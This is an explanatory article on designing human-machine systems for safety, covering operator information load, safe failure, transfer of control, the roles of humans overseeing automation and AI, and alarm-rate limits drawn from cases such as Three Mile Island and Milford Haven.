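# Designing human-machine systems for safety: operator information load, safe failure, transfer of control and incident logging

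## What human-machine systems are, why they fail, and the four design principles

A human-machine system, or hybrid system, is one whose result depends on both a machine and a person. In a supermarket's self-checkout area, for example, eight tills scan goods and take payment, while one attendant clears weight errors, checks customers' ages and restarts frozen tills. The length of the queue depends on the tills, the attendant and how well they work together, including whether she can see at a glance which till needs attention and whether the screen shows why it stopped.

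An operator is the person who monitors, corrects or takes over from a machine while it is in use. A pilot flying on autopilot is an operator, and so is a doctor reading a scan that software has already marked. Human-factors engineering is the design of equipment and tasks around measured human abilities and limits. US railway law, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), defines human factors as a "body of knowledge about human limitations, human abilities, and other human characteristics" that designers are to take into account. The current Code of Federal Regulations keeps that wording and uses "human-machine interface" for the controls and displays through which people and machines interact.

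Four principles from this discipline matter most when a person shares work with automation: limiting the information the operator must process, making the system fail into a safe state, transferring control smoothly, and recording enough to explain an incident. Each principle addresses particular ways hybrid systems fail.

### How hybrid systems fail

A human-machine system can fail even when every part works. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite a Boeing report of 75 fatal accidents involving the world's commercial jets between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component had failed and the aircraft's systems were working as designed. Feary and Roth credit automation with an overall gain in reliability and safety. But once engineers have removed most of the breakdowns, a larger share of the remaining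 accidents comes from how parts, people and circumstances interact.

Human-machine systems can fail by overloading the operator. Information load is the amount of information an operator must notice, understand and act on in a given time. It tends to peak when something goes wrong, because one fault can disturb many readings and set off many alarms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that operators of industrial process plants need alarms to find the faulty part of a large installation quickly, but that a mass of flashing red lights will only confuse them. Operators who take over in an emergency can also add to their own load if their first corrections are clumsy, because they then have to correct those as well.

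Having too little to do also causes problems for operators. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in a person who watches automation instead of doing the task. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance, including Mackworth's from 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. People who control a process by hand also keep a mental picture of it, made up less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions about what comes next, and this picture takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called by an alarm to a process that has been running itself has no such time to prepare, and so lacks situation awareness,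 which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

Loss of skill is slower. Experienced process operators can move a plant from one steady level to another with very few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. Novices overshoot, and the output oscillates around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who spends long enough watching the plant rather than controlling it becomes a novice again. The fine judgement of how much to adjust, and when, suffers most. Diagnostic knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use most often.

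Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even careful operators can develop it. Bainbridge observed that people stop monitoring automation effectively when it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers traditionally tried to counter this by making operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Trusting a machine too little can also be fatal. In July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev collided near Lake Constance in Germany after an automatic collision-avoidance system gave one instruction and an air traffic controller, almost immediately, gave a different one. According to Feary and Roth, the controller's instruction prevailed, and it was the wrong one. Operators therefore need to match their trust to how reliable the machine is in the situation in front of them, which is much harder to teach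 than distrust.

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or who is in control. Feary and Roth describe a Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam in February 2009 with a failed radar altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the ground. Its false readings caused the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, to reduce thrust below what the approach required, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The flight deck indicated what the autothrottle was doing, but it used the same indication for two different behaviours. The crew would have expected one of them, but the other was in effect.

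Confusion over who is in control can be just as destructive. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors and injured 48. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither of the two helmsmen noticed it. The ship changed direction unexpectedly and seemed impossible to steer. The Navy later charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system across its destroyers.

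### Bainbridge's ironies

"Ironies of Automation", a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, is still the best short explanation of why these failures occur together. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect.

Bainbridge started from a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient and so tries to remove them. But designers also make errors, which later cause operating problems. (She acknowledged that people with data on this were reluctant to publish it because the figures are hard to interpret.) Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody chose with a human in mind.

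The tasks left to operators are usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over well requires practised manual skills and a current understanding of the process, but operators lose both when the automation does the work. Something is already wrong with the process when they take over, so the situation calls for unusual actions. Operators should be more skilled and less loaded than average to handle it, but they probably won't be.

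Monitoring an automatic controller is no easier. Engineers install the controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job well. If a computer weighs more variables than the operator can, and does it faster, the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". A capable controller can also hide a fault by compensating for drift in the readings until the drift exceeds what it can correct. By then the operator has missed the early signs of the fault.

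Automation that seldom needs help gives its operators little practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. However, operators can use a simulator to rehearse only the faults that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants might depend on skills that their first supervisors had learnt by doing the work by hand, and that later operators would have no chance to acquire.

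Bainbridge's paper is more an argument than an experiment, and some of the evidence in it is mixed. She cites Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlling a single loop did better by hand, while people in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do, did better with an autopilot. Relief from a heavy load can be worth some loss of awareness. The evidence supports her on the narrower matter of noticing faults. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected system failures better while controlling by hand than while monitoring automation. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted 1,800 scholarly works that cited Bainbridge by November 2016, and considered the problems she raised unresolved.

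Feary and Roth suggest that the ironies of automation are less severe in predictable settings. They write that automation has done well where designers could describe, control and anticipate the environment, and they name driverless trains, household robots and process control, which is Bainbridge's own field. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to systems where surprises are common enough to require a person but too rare to keep that person in practice.

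### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers who add people to a system because they distrust machines run into the same difficulty as engineers who add machines because they distrust people. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the MABA-MABA trap, after "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At", the headings of the lists that engineers once used to divide tasks between the two. Engineers doubted such lists long before lawyers took an interest. Bainbridge reported the complaint that the lists don't cover how the person and the computer will work together.

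People and machines often lose their individual strengths when they work together. Machines are mostly good at repetitive work and bad at unfamiliar situations, while people are mostly good at judging context, so lawmakers can fall into the trap of assuming that adding a person to a machine combines both strengths. But a person needs time, information and spare attention to judge context well, and the machine affects all three. A slow person can also hold up a fast machine, and a biased person can make its results inconsistent.

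An automated car, for example, may follow the curves of a motorway very well but fail to identify debris on the road. A driver who has been idle cannot make sense of the scene instantly, so the obvious rule of handing over control when debris appears can fail. The US road-safety regulator found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, gave up control less than one second before impact, so that a human was nominally driving each time. Crootof and colleagues suspect that liability law encourages such handovers, because the person at the wheel is likely to bear the blame. They raise the possibility that Tesla intended to shift blame this way, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

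The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 involved no handover of control. Human error alone does not explain the accident. Staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, but they were responding to mechanical failures with instruments that showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. A law requiring a human in the control room would have made no difference, because the room was already staffed.

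People do catch machine errors, sometimes many of them. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person had been involved, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap may not be due to the reviewers alone, but they probably prevented some errors, even though 44% is still a high error rate. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that people assisted by AI get better results than either people or AI alone, and for some time mixed teams of humans and computers did play better chess than either.

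Crootof and colleagues accept that such combinations exist, and they take no general position on whether a person or a machine should make a decision. They object to lawmakers assuming the benefit without designing for it. More than forty government policies already require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, by a count they cite, but policymakers rarely state which of the many possible roles the person should fill.

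### Where the four principles come from

Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole system, using methods borrowed from engineers. For safe failure and smooth transfer of control, they cite a 2009 essay by Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines. The essay also calls for recorders. Murphy and Woods wanted to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. They objected that these laws make the robot responsible for safety. A robot is legally a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to stop it.

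Their own three laws put the duty back on people:

1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that this allows a smooth transfer of control and is consistent with the other two laws.

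Murphy and Woods thought the first law requires safe failure and recording, among other things. A robot that loses its radio link should return home, and one that loses satellite positioning should stop moving. They complained that designers still did not routinely build in such behaviour, although some disturbance is virtually certain even when nobody can predict which. A robot should also carry a black box to help accident investigators and the engineers who have to find the fault. The third law explicitly requires smooth transfer of control. This requirement draws on decades of research into pilots and autopilots, in which "bumpy" transfers are a familiar source of trouble.

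The limit on information load comes from a US railway regulation, *Appendix E to Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets design criteria for human-machine interfaces. Crootof and colleagues point to its requirement that designers minimise the operator's information-processing load.

In 2023, Crootof and colleagues proposed that lawmakers apply these existing ideas to algorithmic systems in general. They recommend safe failure, smooth transfer of control and black boxes as ways to make a system resilient, and discuss information load separately, as part of effective regulation. Their advice also covers training, workloads and the operator's authority within the organisation, so the four principles are only the technical part of it. They warn that their models of good regulation (railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices) come from fields where failures injure or kill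 people. The burden of such detailed rules may outweigh their benefits where less is at stake.

The following table pairs each principle with the failures it answers.

| Principle | Failures it answers |
|---|---|
| Limit the information the operator must process | Overload; automation bias in operators who have no time to check; mode confusion when the crucial indication disappears among others |
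| Fail into a safe state | The out-of-the-loop problem and loss of skill, when no operator could respond well enough in time |
| Transfer control smoothly | The out-of-the-loop problem, by giving operators time to rebuild awareness; mode confusion about who is in control |
| Record enough to explain an incident | Any of these failures, when investigators might otherwise put it down to operator error |

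The principles can conflict. Handing control to a person is sometimes the safest way to fail, but an automatic response may be safer when the reaction has to be very fast, and the designer may have to stop the operator from overriding it. The four principles are least effective against loss of skill. Safe failure and smooth transfer reduce the skill an operator needs in an emergency, but only practice restores lost skill.

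### An example: 40 delivery vehicles

As a hypothetical example of these principles, a remote centre supports 40 automated delivery vehicles that drive at 50 km/h. Each vehicle sends a request for help once every two hours on average, and each request occupies an operator for three minutes. The operator can either answer a question, such as whether the vehicle may cross a solid line to pass a parked van, or drive the vehicle remotely.

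Together the 40 vehicles send 20 requests an hour. Each request takes three minutes, which makes 60 minutes of work every hour, so one operator could run the centre if she never paused and no two requests overlapped.

Each vehicle looks almost self-sufficient, running without human help for about 117 minutes in every 120. The operator's situation, however, is close to the one Bainbridge described. She may not have looked at this vehicle for two hours, and the whole request takes three minutes, whereas the plant operators of 1983 might spend a quarter of an hour or more getting a feel for the process. If the vehicle keeps moving at 50 km/h while she spends ten seconds working out what the cameras show, it travels 139 metres. And if nearly all the requests are questions, she may go a long time without steering anything, until a vehicle gets into a situation that an answer cannot resolve.

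## Deciding what the person is there to do

Someone has to decide what the operator of those 40 vehicles is there to do before anyone designs her screen. The designer defines her role, divides the task between her and the machine, and checks that a real person could do her share. The next step, which designers often skip, is to measure whether the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. Any of these steps may show that nobody should be involved in real time.

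### Naming the role

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person can fill in an automated process.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right results that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient refuses transfusions |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when the machine fails | A pilot takes control when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive |
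| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains a refusal of parole to the prisoner |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people whom the decision affects | A judge passes sentence even where software could predict reoffending |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A doctor makes the final decision after reading the software's recommendation |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | A reviewer signs off results, whether or not she checks them |
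| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader approves each trade that a high-speed program proposes |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | A driver stays in a truck that drives itself |
| Interface | Help other people use the machine | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software |

One person often fills several of these roles at once, and many of the roles have little to do with accuracy. Their importance varies with the setting. For example, dignity matters a great deal in criminal sentencing but hardly at all when an automated defence system shoots down a missile.

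The right design depends on the person's role. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan. An employee whose job is to correct errors needs the applicant's documents, enough time to reach her own view, and the power to reverse the refusal. If her job is only to justify the refusal, she doesn't need that power, but she does need to see which facts led to the refusal, in terms that the applicant could dispute.

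Accountability is a harder role to design for. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these she is what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome she couldn't affect. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These feelings don't settle who is legally liable, but they suggest that a company can't rely on an operator's sense of responsibility to keep her careful if she has no meaningful choice.

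People also have reasons to misdescribe a role. Professionals who want to protect their jobs may argue that they must be there to catch the machine's errors. Sometimes they are right, but this argument can obscure the option of requiring a better algorithm, which would also avoid the errors that people introduce.

### Dividing the task between person and machine

A role such as error correction consists of many smaller pieces of work, and the machine can do some of them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided a task into four stages:

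1. **Information acquisition:** collecting and sorting the data.
2. **Information analysis:** working out what the data mean and what is likely to happen.
3. **Decision selection:** choosing what to do.
4. **Action implementation:** doing it.

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, so it does much of the analysis. Radiologists or emergency doctors still interpret the images and decide on treatment.

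For decisions, Parasuraman and his co-authors used a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle of the scale deserves the most attention. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. The operator's screen might look almost the same at both levels, but if the operator is distracted, only the level 6 system will act, and it will do so without any human check.

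Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to choose a provisional level of automation for each stage and assess how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness, trust and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong action would be. If the results of either assessment are unsatisfactory, the designer chooses another level and repeats the process.

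The degree of automation rises both as the machine does more within a stage and as it moves into later stages. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments and found that a higher degree of automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. When the automation failed, however, people performed worse if the degree had been higher, and they had less situation awareness. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select the action.

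Eighteen experiments is a small number, and all of them predate today's AI systems. Still, their results are consistent with Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves operators least prepared when they are most needed, and they suggest that problems tend to start when the decision itself is automated. Designers can automate much of the collection and analysis of data, but before automating the decision, they should have a plan for failure that doesn't depend on a well-prepared operator.

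It is possible to divide a task into stages and still give the person no influence over the result. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a test for this, which they take from the theory of computation. They model the automated process as a program that can pause to consult an outside source, called an oracle, and they treat the person as the oracle. A consultation is a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different outputs. Stopping the program doesn't count as an output. This gives three kinds of arrangement, which they illustrate with software that plans a car journey:

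- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The software shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one real query, and the answer is the final output. The software offers the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient route and some others, and the driver picks one.
- **Involved interaction** has more than one real query, and possibly no fixed limit. The driver says she wants to visit her brother. The software asks when she is going and what she has to bring, and might end up suggesting the train.

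Under trivial monitoring, the program computes a function that doesn't depend on the person. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program turns a problem into a single question for the oracle and returns the answer unchanged. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can ask repeatedly and use each answer in later steps. With the same oracle, Turing reductions can solve more problems than many-one reductions. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person sees intermediate steps and can correct them before the program finishes. But the process also branches more often, which makes its behaviour harder to predict and explain.

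This conclusion wrongly assumes that people answer instantly, as the oracle in the theory does. An operator who gets ten questions instead of one has more influence, but also nine more interruptions. The test is more useful for identifying roles that give a person no real influence over the output. If a designer can't find any point where the person's answer would change the output, the person can only stop the machine, and nobody should describe her as correcting it.

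### Checking that a person could do it

A person can have a well-chosen role and still be unable to perform it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions.

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot might need a stop button. For software that assesses university applicants, it may be enough that she can disregard its recommendation and report the problem. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no causal power, and neither does a workplace where everyone ignores her objections.
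- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the job.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. On this view, effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus the right intentions. This suggests that a designer can quickly test any proposed role by imagining an accident and asking whether it would be fair to blame the operator. If it would be unfair, the operator probably couldn't have prevented the accident.

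The conditions include words such as "sufficient" and "suitable", so a designer needs something more specific to check. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the person has to pick out signs of trouble from everything else the system shows her. The signs must reach her in time, and she must notice them and interpret them correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to intervene, and a practical way to do so. When they applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, even though each overseer might have met these requirements individually.

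Attention and motivation depend partly on the task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with a background in psychology or computer science to check an AI system's marking of student answers. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that let them use judgement, such as learning the AI's weaknesses and looking for undeserved points there, or making sure that borderline cases were fair. They also wanted to understand their role and responsibilities clearly. The study consisted of four workshops, so it can't establish how common these reactions are. Anyone who plans to have a person "review all outputs" should first calculate how much time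 that person would have for each one.

### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, the person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. In error detection, the person must notice the machine's inadequate behaviour themselves and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person must override the machine when it is wrong, and only then, reliably enough that the two together outperform either alone.

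People who propose to combine human and machine often promise synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, which Vaccaro and her co-authors put on a common scale called Hedges' g:

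g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also corrects for small samples. A g of −0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation lower than what it was compared with.

The human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, the AI helped the people, but the experimenters would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two.

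The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
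|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at the task overrule it at the wrong moments. If they are right, this would make Bainbridge's irony about monitoring more serious, because staff whom a machine outperforms would also be poor judges of when to correct it.

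The type of task also made a statistically significant difference. Combinations showed a loss in performance when participants chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). Performance seemed to improve when participants created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but with only 34 comparisons the gain could have been chance. Explanations and confidence scores, two remedies that designers favour, had no significant effect.

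The average may not apply to a particular system. The results varied enormously between experiments, and the analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to be conclusive.

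Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't measure the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20.

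This newer analysis qualifies the older one. Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, and people gained more from AI that explained itself. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because the experiments differed in other respects and the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after reading them in full.

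One way to divide a task is to let the machine handle the cases where its predictions are most certain. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the machine proposes a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the machine goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In certain tasks, people restricted to the proposed set made more accurate decisions. The person spends her time on doubtful cases, but she never sees those where the machine's only answer is wrong.

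Both analyses by Vaccaro and her co-authors measure average performance in experiments, while many operators are there for rare emergencies. A pilot who flies slightly less smoothly than the autopilot may still be worth having on board in case it fails. The averages are therefore stronger evidence against having a person approve routine decisions than against keeping one for emergencies. The findings of Onnasch and her co-authors on failed automation are a better guide to handover.

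### When nobody should be involved in real time

A person can prevent harm only if she can notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. No display or training programme will help if the time available is shorter than a human reaction. There is also no need for a person when the machine does better alone, its remaining errors are tolerable, and no other role requires one. In the hotel-review experiment, the human reviewers lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%, so they should have been left out unless they were needed to explain the verdicts or take responsibility for them.

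Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may not be feasible where many AI models or agents interact, because the resulting behaviour can be hard to interpret. They suggest that such systems may also need containment, meaning limits that developers build in before deployment.

People can still oversee the system on a slower schedule. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight when it leads to changes in the system, and compliance oversight when it enforces rules and contracts. In the hospital example, a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. This work may suit people better than watching every scan, because they have time to think and evidence from many cases.

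Leaving people out of real-time decisions is acceptable only if the machine is safe enough by itself. If it isn't, and nobody could correct it in time, the remaining choices are to limit what it does or not to use it. A society may also want a person to make certain decisions even if that makes them somewhat less accurate. France, for example, bans automated decisions in its courts.

### Applying the steps to the 40 vehicles

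In the hypothetical delivery centre, the operator has two roles. When a vehicle asks whether it may cross a solid line to pass a parked van, she corrects a general rule that doesn't fit the situation. When she drives a vehicle out of trouble, she provides resilience. The company should also write down that preventing sudden collisions is not her job. If a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, she has two seconds before impact and may be looking at another vehicle.

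For the parked van, the company could divide the work as follows.

| Stage | Vehicle | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Films the road and selects the most useful views | Asks for another view if she needs one |
| Information analysis | Marks the van and any oncoming traffic, and shows why it stopped | Judges whether the van is parked or about to move |
| Decision selection | Offers several options | Chooses one |
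| Action implementation | Drives, and brakes for obstacles | Cancels the manoeuvre if she sees a problem |

Her role depends on how many options the vehicle offers. If it proposes only to pass the van, and stays where it is when she refuses, she is a trivial monitor by Chiodo and colleagues' test. She makes a real choice if it offers to pass, wait or take another street.

She has causal power as long as the radio link works, and a stationary vehicle gives her time to understand the scene. Her attention is more of a problem. Even with no requests, she could give each of 40 vehicles only 90 seconds an hour, which is too little to detect errors by watching. The realistic aim is handover, so the vehicles have to detect when they have reached their limits and request help. At night she has too little to do. With five vehicles on the road, she would get two or three requests an hour, or about seven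 and a half minutes of work. Sterz and colleagues use nearly the same example, a fleet so dull to oversee that a normal person's mind wanders. Her intentions also depend partly on the company, because a bonus for closing requests quickly would give her a reason to approve whatever the vehicle proposes.

Finally, the company can test whether she improves the decisions. Suppose it takes 1,000 past requests for which it knows the right answer. The software alone gets 940 right, operators alone get 900, and operators who see the software's suggestion get 925. By this count, adding operators makes the decisions worse, as adding human reviewers did with the hotel reviews. But suppose ten of the software's 60 errors would have sent a vehicle into oncoming traffic, and the operators caught all ten. The company could let the software handle the ordinary questions and send the operators only those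 that involve the oncoming lane.

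## Keeping the operator's information load within limits

If the delivery company lets software answer the ordinary questions, its operators have fewer requests to handle. This usually helps, and the US railway rule requires designers to minimise information load. But people also perform badly when they have too little to do, so designers have to avoid both extremes.

### Why too much and too little both cause errors

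An overloaded operator runs out of time. Each alert takes a few seconds to notice, understand and deal with, so a queue forms if alerts arrive faster than she can handle them. She then has to spend more time choosing which ones to neglect, often before she knows what they mean.

Frequent useless alerts also lead the operator to expect false alarms. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues describe a reading that hovers around its alarm limit and keeps setting off the same alarm. The operator loses confidence in that alarm, and the next time it sounds, her first guess is that it is false.

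Underload affects the operator's attention and memory. Bainbridge noted that attention to an uneventful display soon fades. Faas and colleagues point out that people who oversee AI for long periods may find the work monotonous and remote from their expertise. An operator who has been underloaded for most of a shift can become overloaded when a problem occurs, because they have to deal with it and work out the state of the system at the same time.

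An operator needs real work to stay awake, because unnecessary alerts would only teach her to dismiss them. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, written for reviewers of nuclear control rooms, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) suggest that the division of work could change with the situation, and that staff may need to work at several levels of automation to keep their skills. In a quiet hour, an operator might do some of the machine's normal work by hand.

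### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of the Three Mile Island reactor opened as designed to release pressure, then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Many alarms were lit even on ordinary days, and a shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52.

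The operators might have coped with the alarms if the panel had shown them where the water was going. But the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island explained that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators assumed that the valve had closed. If they had known it was still open, they could have shut a backup valve and kept the accident minor.

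The panel also left the operators to interpret its readings. It displayed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but did not directly indicate that this combination meant the water was turning into steam. An engineer at a desk could have worked this out, but the operators had to do it while a hundred alarms distracted them.

The Commission criticised the control room, the operators' training, their confusing procedures and the industry's failure to pass on a warning from an earlier, similar incident. It thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation but found it seriously deficient in an accident. All the commissioners agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements to the room would have made the accident much easier to manage.

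British investigators found some of the same faults fifteen years later, after an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to the Health and Safety Executive's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut when the control system showed it as open. The displays gave no overview of the process, and too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

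HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling* reports that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if each alarm had taken only 20 seconds, they would have required about 92 minutes of work. The operators had 22 minutes between them, so they could not have kept up however well trained or diligent they were.

### How many alarms a person can handle

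After Milford Haven, engineers tried to quantify the limit. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces the guide's bands for a single operator's console and adds two descriptions missing from the guide.

| Situation | Alarms in 10 minutes | Description |
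|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | Fewer than 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| | 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding (added) |
| | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| | More than 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| After a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable, unless several alarms need a complex response |
| | 10 to 20 | Possibly hard to cope with (added) |
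| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Excessive; operators are very likely to abandon the alarm system |

ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation, uses similar values. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives them as one to two alarms per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. Drawing on the ISA standard and the EEMUA guide, *Lead process safety metrics* from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an "alarm flood" as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five per ten minutes.

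EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of the guide, so anyone writing a contract or rule should check the figures there rather than rely on the 1999 bands.

The limit of ten after an upset has some evidence behind it, although researchers gathered it after EEMUA had published the number. Reising and two other colleagues watched videos of operators responding to upsets in a realistic training simulator. They estimated that an operator needed about 49 seconds per alarm on average. Earlier research on mental workload suggested that people should not be busy for more than 80% of the time available, which gives:

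49 seconds ÷ 0.8 ≈ 61 seconds per alarm

That is about one alarm a minute, or ten in ten minutes.

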